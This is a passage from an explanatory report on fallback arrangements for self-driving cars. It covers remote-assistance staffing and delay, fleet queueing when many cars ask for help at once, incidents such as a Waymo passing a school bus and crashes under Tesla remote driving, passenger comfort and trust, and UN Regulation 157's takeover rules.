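| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
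| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Several US centers | No | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No | Usually 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Texas and Pittsburgh | No | Not disclosed |

Delay matters most in remote driving. If the link takes a quarter of a second each way, the person sees the road as it was a quarter of a second ago, and the car brakes a quarter of a second after the person presses the pedal. In that half second, a car travels 6.7 m at 30 mph, 2.2 m at 10 mph and less than half a meter at 2 mph. The person's reaction time adds to the delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

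The office also criticizes Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, whose connection is a tenth of a second slower. For remote assistance, this objection is weak because the worker needs seconds to look and answer anyway. A cyclist can appear or a gap can close during those seconds wherever the worker sits, so people's safety depends on the car's own check before it moves.

When the link to remote staff fails completely, a Waymo can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over, according to the company's letter, and if a whole center fails, another takes over. Motional, Nuro and Zoox also program their cars to stop safely without help. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers a request.

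Markey's office raises a stronger objection, which is that this assumes the car can get off the road without the guidance it requested. A car that requests help because every way forward looks blocked may not find a way to the curb either.

### What it costs to staff a fleet

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the assistants work in the United States, including a team that handles collisions, police and towing. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, though they have since relaxed the rule. Under the earlier rule, a fleet of Waymo's size would have needed about 1,000 operators on duty.

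Putting a safety driver in every car would take far more labor than remote assistance. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 267,000 hours assuming an average speed of 15 mph. Staffing 70 remote posts around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, so safety drivers would work about 23 hours for every hour of remote assistance.

If safety drivers and remote assistants each cost $30 an hour, safety drivers would add $2 per mile, or about $20 to each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips, and remote assistants would add about 88 cents per trip. These figures leave out supervisors, offices, the field crews who retrieve stranded cars, and the hours that safety drivers would spend in parked or charging cars. Even if remote assistance cost five times this estimate, safety drivers would still cost more than four times as much.

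The extra money would buy protection against errors that the software doesn't notice. In Schwall and colleagues' analysis of Waymo's 2019 driving, safety drivers prevented one contact per 226,000 miles. At $2 a mile, preventing each one would have cost about $450,000, and many of these contacts would have been minor. The cost of preventing each contact rises as the software improves, which gives companies a strong reason to remove the driver even if the driver still does some good.

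### When many cars ask at once

A small remote team works only as long as few cars need help at the same moment. In a hypothetical fleet of 500 cars, 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On a normal day, each car asks for help once per hour of driving. That makes about eight requests a minute, so cars hardly ever wait.

Then the traffic lights fail across the city. Each car now asks once per 5 minutes of driving and stands still until it gets an answer. At first, all 500 cars are moving and send 100 requests a minute, so the queue grows by 60 cars a minute. The growth slows because standing cars don't send new requests. It ends when the moving cars send only as many requests as the staff can answer:

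cars moving ÷ 5 minutes = 40 requests per minute, so 200 cars are moving

The other 300 cars are stopped. The staff release 40 of them a minute, so each car waits 300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 minutes. It then drives for about 5 minutes before it needs their help again. The fleet gets close to this state quickly, with about 260 cars stopped after ten minutes.

| Staff | Cars moving | Cars standing | Time standing |
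|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 20 | 200 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 200 | 3.3 minutes |
| 40 | 400 | 100 | 1.25 minutes |

The first row also applies to 20 workers who take a full minute per answer, which is plausible in an emergency because the questions are harder. Even with enough staff that a worker was always free, about 45 cars would be stopped at any moment, because each answer would still take half a minute.

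Improving the software so that cars request help less often works about as well as adding staff. If each car sent only one request per 10 minutes of driving, 20 workers could keep 400 cars moving, as many as 40 could at the higher rate. A company can make that change before the next emergency, but it can't train 20 extra people in the ten minutes it takes for the queue to form. Waymo chose the software remedy after the power cut.

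A company could also have each car pull over by itself once it has waited, say, two minutes. That would clear the lanes wherever there is room at the curb, though the passengers would still be stuck.

Waymo plans its staffing from records of requests by city and time of day. These records should predict an ordinary Friday night well, but they include few days when a whole fleet needed help at once.

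### A wrong answer at a school bus

Remote workers also make mistakes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on January 12, 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires oncoming vehicles to stop in this situation, and an empty Waymo was the first to do so. Three human drivers then passed the bus.

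The Waymo sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After another human driver went by, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

Markey's office wonders whether the assistant lacked a US driver's license or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither explanation seems likely. The assistant worked from Michigan, and Waymo's assistants without US licenses are overseas. The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so images a fraction of a second old would still have shown them. The assistant may have misread the picture, misunderstood the question or pressed the wrong button, but the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

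The office's more important question is why this car obeyed dangerous advice when all seven companies say their cars ignore it. The car probably obeyed because it had asked about a fact rather than a path. If a worker proposes a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. But a car asks whether a bus is loading students because it can't reliably tell on its own, so it has little to check the answer against. The road past the bus was presumably clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong.

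A developer could require a second person to confirm a "No" but not a "Yes", because a wrong "Yes" causes a short delay while a wrong "No" could kill a child. If each person wrongly answered "No" 1% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. But they would share some errors because they would look at the same pictures, and every second opinion would lengthen the queue.

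The case is one of several in which Waymos passed school buses. A month earlier, Waymo had told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 cars for a software update because of the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymos, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### Crashes under remote driving

Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA include five collisions that happened after a remote operator took control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. The article relies on the news site Electrek's reading of federal data released in September 2026.

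| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, after driving onto a curb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump | Not given |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

In the first case, an employee on board could not get the car to move, so a remote operator took over, accelerated and turned left into the fence. In Dallas, the car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. In the August crash in Austin, it was squeezing between a utility pole and a dumpster in an alley. Both August crashes damaged only property, and neither car had a passenger.

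These five make up 14% of the 36 robotaxi crashes that Tesla had reported by then. Remote operators take over where the software is already stuck, often in tight spaces, so comparing them with ordinary driving would be unfair, even though 14% looks like a lot for something the company describes as a rare last resort. A better comparison would be with field employees who drive cars out of the same kinds of places, though they arrive later and can get out and look.

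The two crashes at 8 and 9 mph suggest that Tesla's 10 mph limit is too high for remote driving. Tesla hasn't disclosed its delay, but if it totals half a second, a car at 9 mph travels 2 m before a command to brake takes effect. The car also hits with about 20 times the energy it would have at 2 mph. A lower limit would slow each rescue, but most of these moves are probably short.

### How often people intervene

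Nobody outside the companies can calculate the rate of these errors, because all seven refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. Most of those that gave a reason said the figures were confidential.

Waymo argues that the number of requests isn't relevant to judging its software, because its cars often request help they don't need and usually resolve the problem before staff respond. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey also asked what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan, and Waymo withheld that too. Counting plan changes per thousand miles would avoid Waymo's objection.

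The figures that companies disclose can mislead. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This shows that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles relative to the other situations they need help with, but not that they ask for help less often.

If 70 people cover 3,000 Waymos, they can't be secretly driving the fleet, since they can drive at most 70 cars at once. Human Progress argues from this ratio that the cars must handle the vast majority of situations alone, but the staff could still be giving frequent short answers to the cars' requests for help. If each answer took 30 seconds and everyone were always busy, 70 people could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 3 miles the fleet drives. The real number is surely lower, but the staffing figures don't show by how much.

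In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance, spending several days at one of its centers. It confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed industry guidance and that staff assisted the vehicles but did not drive them remotely. An audit of procedures can show that Waymo trains and tests its staff properly, but not how often they give a wrong answer.

### Getting a stopped car moving again

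A remote worker helps a hesitating car by answering one question. Restarting a car after a minimal risk maneuver is harder, because the worker has to find out why it stopped and whether the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin examine this step for privately owned cars and find almost no guidance on it in regulations and standards.

They sort their list of nearly 30 reasons for stopping into three groups. Some, such as a broken sensor, a lost radio link or a fog bank, arise within the conditions the car was designed for. Others arise when the car reaches the limits of those conditions. The rest are events the designers didn't foresee or decided to leave out, including misbehavior by the occupants.

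The checks needed before a stopped car drives on depend on why it stopped. If it lost its radio link, a stable connection may be enough. If it stopped because of fog, the operator has to judge whether the road further on is clear too. If the main power supply failed, the car may still be able to drive, but it would have no backup if something else went wrong. EU rules allow a fully automated car to drive on only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

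The operator then has three choices: send the car back into traffic, leave it where it is, or have it drive slowly to a better place. Kröger and Brettin point out that resolving the original problem doesn't always justify a restart. When heavy rain ends, a car on a highway shoulder can drive again, but it has to pull out from a standstill into fast traffic. Moving a car out of a live lane is also risky, because the connection may fail halfway and other drivers no longer expect the car to move.

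Whether a remote operator should move a stopped car can depend on where it stopped. In the invented figures for stopping places, a 40-minute wait for a tow truck adds a risk of 0.032 on a freeway shoulder and 0.004 on a side street. If a restart carries a risk of 0.01, the operator should move the car from the shoulder but leave it on the side street. In reality, the operator has to estimate the risk of a restart remotely, mainly with data from the car that has just failed.

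Kröger and Brettin think remote operators are rather likely to make mistakes, because they may go from doing nothing to handling an urgent problem within moments, may have several cars to deal with, and must understand what is happening inside each car as well as around it. Sometimes leaving the car where it is and moving it both carry an unacceptable risk.

But they give no error rate. The job may also be easier for staff at a robotaxi company, who see the same model of car stop in the same streets every week. Kröger and Brettin think the experience of such control centers would be very valuable if companies shared it.

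A restart apparently went well after a collision in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, a Waymo going 17 mph braked but hit a student pedestrian, who fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police.

But Waymo's software is designed to pull over after it detects a collision, whether or not a remote worker confirms that one happened, according to the company's letter to Markey. The Cruise crash showed that pulling over is safe only if the car can first rule out that someone is underneath.

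### Keeping remote driving to places with a safe stop

Some developers hope to use remote driving where the software can't drive safely. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, use the example of a construction site to explain the danger. An automated car reaches the site, which is outside its operational design domain, and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system has to stop it in a place the system isn't designed for. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

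Companies currently decide where to allow remote driving mainly by mobile network quality. Brettin and colleagues consider this a poor basis for a safety case, because network quality depends on cell towers and other users' data traffic, neither of which the carmaker controls.

They propose instead that a car should be driven remotely only where a dedicated onboard system can bring it to an adequate minimal risk condition without any connection. The network could then fail at any time without leaving the car in an undefined state. Kröger and Brettin suggest the same principle for automated driving, that a car shouldn't go where it can't stop acceptably.

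When a remotely driven car loses its connection, braking in a straight line may not be enough. In earlier simulations of an urban road, several of the same researchers judged such braking unsafe with another vehicle behind the car, given their assumptions about braking and reaction times. The onboard system therefore has to take account of the car's surroundings. Other researchers have proposed keeping a corridor ahead of the car free so that it can always brake within it, but that does not address the traffic behind.

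A car that can stop safely in a construction site might also be able to drive through it without a remote driver, but driving through is harder. To stop, the car has to find free space and avoid people for a few seconds, while driving through also requires it to work out which cones mark the lane and what a worker's hand signal means. The proposal is most useful where stopping is much easier than driving through. Where both are hard, it would forbid remote driving, and someone would have to go and fetch the car.

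The test is much more demanding at higher speeds. Braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 22 m to stop from 30 mph, 2.5 m from 10 mph and 10 cm from 2 mph. At walking pace or below, simply halting when the link drops may be enough on a quiet street. On a freeway, halting could leave the car half in a live lane, so even Waymo's 2 mph tool needs a plan for losing the connection partway to the shoulder.

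## What passengers experience

Most trips in a self-driving car involve no fallback, so a passenger's comfort depends mainly on how the car drives in ordinary traffic. Researchers have studied this mostly in simulators, where the same person can ride the same road several times while the car's driving style changes.

### Gentle driving

Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, put 24 licensed drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each person rode about five miles of simulated English road in three driving styles. Two were recordings of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive. The third came from software trained on ten people's driving.

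The 24 participants found the defensive human style more comfortable than the aggressive human style or the software's driving (p < 0.001 for both). In a group this small, a result that clear means most of them agreed. The aggressive driver and the software got similar overall ratings. Each human style was recorded from a single person, though, so the defensive style may have rated well partly because that driver was unusually smooth.

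Why a car brakes matters to passengers, as well as how hard it brakes. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025), 32 people rode up to a stop sign in a moving simulator, in a calm driving style and a more dynamic one. In some runs a pedestrian crossed in front of the car. Participants turned a knob throughout to show how comfortable they felt.

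Passengers' comfort fell as the car cornered and braked, and it fell further in the dynamic driving style than in the calm one. The pedestrian made no significant difference in the calm style but doubled the drop in comfort in the dynamic style, although the car slowed in exactly the same way with or without the pedestrian. Passengers were reacting to what would happen if the car braked too late. A car may therefore have to brake earlier for a person than for a painted line for passengers to feel equally safe.

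*Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort* (Asua, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, 2025) found that forward, backward and sideways acceleration cause much more discomfort than vertical movement. Driving style affects that acceleration, so a motion planner has a lot of influence over how the ride feels. The simulator studies provide less evidence about carsickness. Only two of van Elburg and colleagues' participants mentioned slight unease, but the rides were short, and someone reading during an hour of stop-and-go traffic could feel much worse.

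### When caution spoils the ride

The careful driver in these experiments also drove smoothly, but in dense traffic a careful car can give quite a rough ride. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China, aged 19 to 29, and took 22 rides themselves. Most of the users had ridden with Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu. Some complained that other drivers kept cutting in front of the cautious robotaxis, and one in Wuhan said that her car braked hard every time this happened.

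The following-distance rule described earlier shows how this can happen. With the cautious settings, a car at 15 m/s needs a gap of 50 m. Suppose another driver merges into the middle of that gap at the same speed, leaving 25 m. The rule makes the robotaxi brake at 3 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again, which takes about 1.25 seconds and slows the car by a quarter. The passenger feels a sharp slowdown for no obvious reason. The car then opens up another long gap, which another driver may merge into.

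Hesitation also annoyed riders in Deng and He's study. One said that a robotaxi doesn't react until the car ahead has fully moved off, and by then another car may have slipped in. Another rider remembered seeing a robotaxi stand still for more than 30 minutes, letting everybody else go first.

In *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, one participant complained that braking jolted the car, and another wanted it to slow down earlier for pedestrians at crosswalks. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) found tentative signs that people felt safer when the car moved more smoothly and took longer to overtake.

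Cautious driving makes a ride more comfortable when the car brakes earlier and more gently, but less comfortable when it brakes more often or waits for a perfect gap. Surprise also affects comfort. One of Deng and He's riders, who expected his robotaxi to be well behaved, was shocked when it suddenly cut into another lane, though he might not have noticed a taxi driver doing the same.

### A car that drives like its owner

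*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would like a car that copied their own driving style. Fifteen students drove a simulated route. In a later session, they rode through parts of it in four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that nobody would recognize their own driving.

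On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). The difference was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and was significant in only two of the four driving tasks. The test also treated 61 ratings from 15 people as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

The students' beliefs about their own driving were less accurate. On each task, at least 80% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and the correlation between the two was 0.86. But the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of only 0.40 with how they actually drove. One student watched a replay of his or her own driving and complained that the car left too much room.

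*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) also supports the idea that people like a driving style they believe is their own, whether or not it is. In that simulator study, only 47% of participants clearly noticed general differences between the styles. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025) found no link between people's errors and risk-taking when driving and their attitudes to automated vehicles.

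A car that copied its owner's driving would therefore probably be a little too aggressive for them. A fairly defensive default with a choice of modes seems better, and several of Deng and He's riders asked for such a choice, including a faster mode for when they were late. Another rider thought it safer to have no choice, because she feared being blamed if she told the car to hurry and it crashed.

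### Stopping without an explanation

A single unexpected stop doesn't seem to damage trust much. *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal* reports participants' trust on a scale from 0 to 10. Trust averaged 7.11 before their journeys, 9.16 after a journey with an unexpected stop and 9.00 after one with an expected stop. Both increases are about 0.8 standard deviations, and trust did not differ significantly between the two kinds of stop.

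Any uneventful ride might have raised trust, so the stops themselves may not have been the cause. In *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, 12 of the 24 people who began with the automated car said their trust grew during the session. One of them gained trust mainly from seeing the car react to a complex situation before they could. Some of van Elburg and colleagues' participants also trusted the calm car more after it braked in good time for the pedestrian.

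Passengers can easily understand why a robotaxi stops for a pedestrian, but many of the stops that users describe are harder to understand. One of Deng and He's riders was in a car that switched on its hazard lights and stopped in the middle of the road because of what looked like a windblown bag. On another trip, his car met a second robotaxi at a turn, and they faced each other for 10 or 20 minutes while the screen showed only that there was a car ahead. Another rider saw the words "sensor lost" on the dashboard and did not know whether to worry.

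Riders mostly wanted to know why the car had stopped and how long it would stay there. One suggested that the car could also offer a different route. The explanations they got gave little detail. One regular user said she always got the same message, which attributed the stop to slightly complex traffic. Most riders wanted explanations only when something unusual happened, though one also wanted them for lane changes.

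Many of the 41 participants in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance* also thought they would be more comfortable if they could confirm that the car had detected what was around it and understand its decisions. These requests don't prove that explanations work, but a study by Gu and colleagues, which Deng and He cite, provides some experimental support. In that study, detailed text helped keep passengers' sense of safety steady during incidents.

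Explaining a stop honestly can be difficult, because the car may have stopped for an object it can't classify. It could still tell the passenger that it has asked for help and estimate the wait. In the earlier example of a citywide signal failure, where each car stood for 7.5 minutes at a time, a countdown could keep a passenger calmer than a message about the car ahead.

A company can't rely on cabin cameras to find out which passengers are frightened. Van Elburg and colleagues ran facial-recognition software on 24 of their participants during the most uncomfortable ride. Fifteen showed no detectable reaction. Of the nine who showed one, eight looked happy at some point, and fear was never the dominant expression.

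### Trip time and drop-off places

Cai and Wang (2025), in *From Trial to Deployment*, surveyed people in Wuhan, where Apollo Go runs a large driverless service. They took travel times and fares from the companies' apps and asked people to rank their options for ten trips. One was a 4.7 km journey in the evening rush hour:

| | Robotaxi | Taxi or ride-hailing | Private car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 min | 6 min | None |
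| Time in the car | 14 min | 12 min | 11 min |
| Cost | 10.42 yuan | 12 yuan | 19.74 yuan |
| Trips on time | 80% | 85% | 90% |

The robotaxi spends two minutes (17%) longer on the road than the taxi, but its shorter wait makes up one of those minutes. A passenger might not notice the other. The additional late trips could matter more. One of Deng and He's interviewees, who had taken 67 rides, had learned to book early because a promised five-minute wait often became ten.

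Averages like these also exclude the time passengers spend walking to and from the car. Many of the cars that Deng and He's riders used stopped only at fixed points, and one rider described walking 10 or even 20 minutes to reach one. Cars also stopped 30 to 50 m past the right place. A rider who had chosen his own drop-off point got out beside 200 m of guardrail and walked along the road next to moving traffic, whereas a human driver would have gone a little further if asked.

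Obeying every traffic rule adds some distance, such as an extra kilometer to make a legal U-turn. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in November 2026 also lengthens some trips. But riders liked being able to see the route, and one pointed out that a robotaxi never takes a detour to raise the fare.

### Privacy and an employee on board

In Deng and He's study, riders often enjoyed having nobody else in the car. They chose the music and temperature without asking, and felt free to talk or sit in silence. They mostly knew that cameras were recording them, but minded this less than having a stranger in the front seat. Their main worry was that recordings might leak. Some misunderstood the system, including one who thought the camera worked only during calls.

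Women had a further reason to like having no driver in the car. One rider had been in late-night arguments with taxi drivers and found them intimidating. Another said human drivers sped and rushed through yellow lights at night, so the robotaxi felt safer even when it took longer.

A safety driver takes away some of this privacy but can improve the driving. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* describes its writer's five robotaxi rides in the San Francisco area in October 2026, three with Waymo and one each with Tesla and Zoox, all close to flawless. The article discounts the Tesla ride because an employee sat at the wheel, which makes it easier for a company to let its car drive smoothly and confidently. The software has to leave more room for error when nobody can correct a bad merge.

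Riders may also find a safety operator reassuring while the service is new. One of Deng and He's interviewees trusted robotaxis partly because companies had tested them with safety operators before opening them to the public, but he didn't ask for an operator on his own trips.

Fares don't show whether passengers prefer to ride with or without a safety driver. The price-comparison company Obi (2026) found a median fare of $7.39 for Tesla's robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had safety drivers, and $17.25 for Waymo's driverless cars. The roughly $10 difference doesn't measure the value of riding alone, because Tesla's service was still limited and the company seems to have set its fares low to win customers. A fair test would offer the same car on the same route with and without an employee.

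### Waiting in a stopped car

During one of Deng and He's own rides, the car began to drive abnormally slowly. The researcher panicked and wanted to get out, but couldn't see an emergency button. She eventually found a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service. A remote safety driver then took over and stopped the car. Nobody explained what had gone wrong, then or later.

Deng and He then inspected the emergency equipment and found it would be hard to use in a hurry. A safety video told passengers to press a button to release the door, but a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice. Pony.ai's cars had an SOS button above the front passenger seat, but Deng and He found no explanation of it. One interviewee wanted a physical button that would work without a network connection.

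In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter mentions a passenger who reported being stuck behind a cluster of Waymos for 50 minutes. On a quiet street, a passenger facing a long wait can get out and walk. On a freeway shoulder, the passenger must either stand beside fast traffic or stay in a car that may be hit. A remote worker who can see the road should tell the passenger which to do, because the passenger may see the situation for only a few seconds through a rear window.

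A stopped car also exposes its passenger to people outside. Anyone can hold a robotaxi in place by standing in front of it, since its software is designed not to drive at pedestrians. Activists in San Francisco have also stopped robotaxis with traffic cones. A human driver who felt threatened could sound the horn, reverse or edge forward, but a passenger can only call the company or the police. Without a driver, a woman traveling alone at night is in the car with one less stranger, but she also has less help if someone outside threatens her. A company could reduce this risk by having remote staff answer calls from frightened passengers first.

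A passenger with a disability may not be able to leave the car at all. The guardrail that annoyed one young rider would trap someone in a wheelchair. A blind passenger can't look for a phone icon on a screen, and a deaf passenger can't use a voice call to explain what is wrong. One of Deng and He's riders noticed that a robotaxi can't lift a suitcase. It also can't steady somebody stepping down onto a grass verge, while a safety driver could do both.

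This affects where a car should pull over. The nearest gap at the curb may be best for most people, but for a wheelchair user it may be worth driving another 200 m to a place with a ramp, if the fault allows it. The car would need to know the passenger's needs before the trip, because asking during an emergency is too late. None of Deng and He's interviewees was over 29, and their participant table lists age, gender and education but not disability, so interviews like theirs probably understate these problems.

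### A ride with too little caution

Elliot Slade and his fiancée had the opposite experience when their Waymo drove through a freeway construction zone in May 2026. They wanted the car to stop, and it didn't. In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, Slade says that as the lanes merged in confusion, he assumed the car would pull over and they would be safe. Instead, it accelerated. By his account, it drove at 70 mph for about 20 seconds, which would have taken it more than half a kilometer through the closed lane.

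The couple could do nothing from the back seat. They tried to reach someone at Waymo but got no answer, and they couldn't open the doors at that speed. A Waymo representative came on the line only after the car had left the freeway and parked. She said the experience seemed to have been stressful and asked whether they wanted to continue the journey, but they declined.

SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) describes a second video by Slade as showing that a remote operator had taken over before the trouble began. Waymo says its staff advise its cars and never drive them, so the car had more likely sent a request for help, though the difference would not have mattered to a passenger.

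Waymo said that week that its cars safely get through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. It recorded 13 wrong entries on freeways over 38 days, which at that rate is about one for every 29,000 passes through a zone. Most of those passes are presumably on city streets, so the rate on freeways was probably a good deal higher.

A stop button might have helped the couple, and Deng and He cite earlier research that proposed one to reduce passengers' anxiety. But a sudden stop from 70 mph in a construction lane, with police behind, could have caused a crash. The button would instead have to start a minimal risk maneuver and let the software choose where to stop, and this software had just failed to recognize where it was. A prompt answer from a person who could see the road would have helped more.

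Waymo offered Slade three free rides of up to $40 each. A month later he had used the service one more time and was still anxious, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*. One rider can't show how trust usually recovers, but his trust recovered much more slowly than the stops in the experiments would suggest.

### Free time for the owner who must stay available

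The owner of a Level 3 car has a steering wheel within reach, which Slade did not. People seem to value this. Participants in the study of explanations wanted to be able to take back control whenever they felt uneasy, and one participant in *I don't like things where I do not have control* planned to take over whenever a collision seemed possible, until the car had proved itself.

In return, the owner, as the fallback-ready user, has to stay awake, sober and in the driver's seat, perhaps with only 10 seconds' notice to take over, whereas a robotaxi passenger can fall asleep, drink at dinner or sit in the back with a child. Someone with a 45-minute commute each way can still spend 90 minutes a day on films and calls. Watching a film on a mounted screen delays a takeover less than using a handheld phone.

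An owner who relaxes enough to enjoy this time may also be less useful as a backup driver. In *Under pressure*, people rode in a simulated automated car that suffered a ransomware attack and a screen failure. Those who did not take back control reported more trust in the car than those who did. Whether people took control accounted for about 12% of the variation in trust after each kind of failure. Trust may have kept people from acting, or they may have rated their trust to match what they had done.

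Robotaxi passengers don't always relax. One of Deng and He's riders said she watches the road more in a robotaxi than in an ordinary taxi, where she leaves that to the driver. She has some of a safety driver's burden but no controls to act on what she sees. Her watchfulness may fade with experience, as another rider's early worries about lost signals and flat batteries did.

### What people say and how they travel

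Most opinions about robotaxis come from people who have never ridden in one. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 71% of whom said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable in a driverless car. Among those who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not.

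Part of that gap must exist because nervous people choose not to ride. The experiments that measured trust before and after a ride suggest that the experience of riding also accounts for part of it. The 40% figure is rough because 5% of the sample is only about 250 people.

In Obi's survey, 63% of respondents in states with a robotaxi service said they were comfortable with automated vehicles in January 2026, up from 35% the previous spring. Pew's national figure is only 23%, even counting people who would be only somewhat comfortable. The surveys covered different places and asked different questions, and people who see the cars every day may have got used to them. Obi also found that 57% of men but only 47% of women would trust a robotaxi to pick up a child.

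Dubai's transport authority, a source on the operator's side, reports the highest satisfaction score, 97%, according to Khaleej Times' *Dubai robotaxis travel four million kilometres; customer satisfaction at 97%* (2026). The city was still moving from cars with safety drivers to driverless ones, so the figure doesn't show which kind of ride passengers liked. Satisfaction scores also tend to miss passengers who stopped riding after a bad trip.

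People's actions often differ from what they say. Safety was the top concern in Obi's survey, but riders had earlier taken Waymos enthusiastically at fares 30% to 40% above those of Uber or Lyft. In Cai and Wang's Wuhan study, sensitivity to cost was among the strongest predictors of how often people chose the robotaxi, ahead of trust. But the choices were hypothetical, and about 40% of the 336 respondents had never ridden in a robotaxi, even though the paper's summary describes them all as actual users.

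YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it. Waymo's ridership grew from about 400,000 trips a week in February to more than half a million in November, according to CBS News. Some of that growth came from new cities, so it doesn't prove that people forgave the incidents, but it does show that a company can grow despite a bad reputation, at least while most of its riders have never had a frightening trip.

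A company could measure the effect of such trips from its own bookings. It could compare how soon passengers ride again after an unplanned stop and after an ordinary trip on the same route, and do this separately for stops with and without an explanation. Booking data would also cover passengers who don't answer surveys because they have gone back to taxis.

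## What regulators require of the person and the vehicle

The law, as well as the software, determines whether the owner of a Level 3 car may watch a film and whether a robotaxi must carry an employee. Regulators have had to decide who acts first, how long the car waits and what counts as an adequate stop. Their rules are most precise about the seconds around a takeover and least precise about what happens after the car stops.

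### Ten seconds, then an automatic stop

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is UN Regulation No. 157, which dates from 2020. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with a central divider and no pedestrians or cyclists. It allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h at first and has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". After issuing one, the car must keep driving and must intensify the alert within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal risk maneuver, normally at least 10 seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe fault, it may begin the maneuver immediately and brake harder. If a collision is imminent, a separate provision lets the car use its full braking power.

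At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 m in those 10 seconds and another 163 m while it brakes at 4 m/s², so if the driver doesn't respond, the car travels more than half a kilometer after the first alert. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 m.

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments, and the automatic stop covers the few drivers who take longer. By default, the car stops in its lane, which is often the worst place to stop. The later amendments allow a car that can change lanes to look for a better place.

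The car must also check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, using signs such as blinking or deliberate movement. If the driver falls asleep, the car should therefore issue a takeover request. These checks can't establish that a driver who is awake understands the road ahead.

Few people have used such a car. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan from 2021, Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024. Germany approved Drive Pilot for 95 km/h in December 2024, well below the UN limit. According to press reports in January 2026, Mercedes left the feature out of its revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. In June 2026, the California State Assembly counted one company with a state deployment permit for a Level 3 car. Too few cars are in use for fleet records to show yet how often owners miss the 10-second window.

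In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems, including driverless ones. It relies less on fixed figures such as the 10 seconds and more on audits and the manufacturer's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough.

### Driverless cars in Europe

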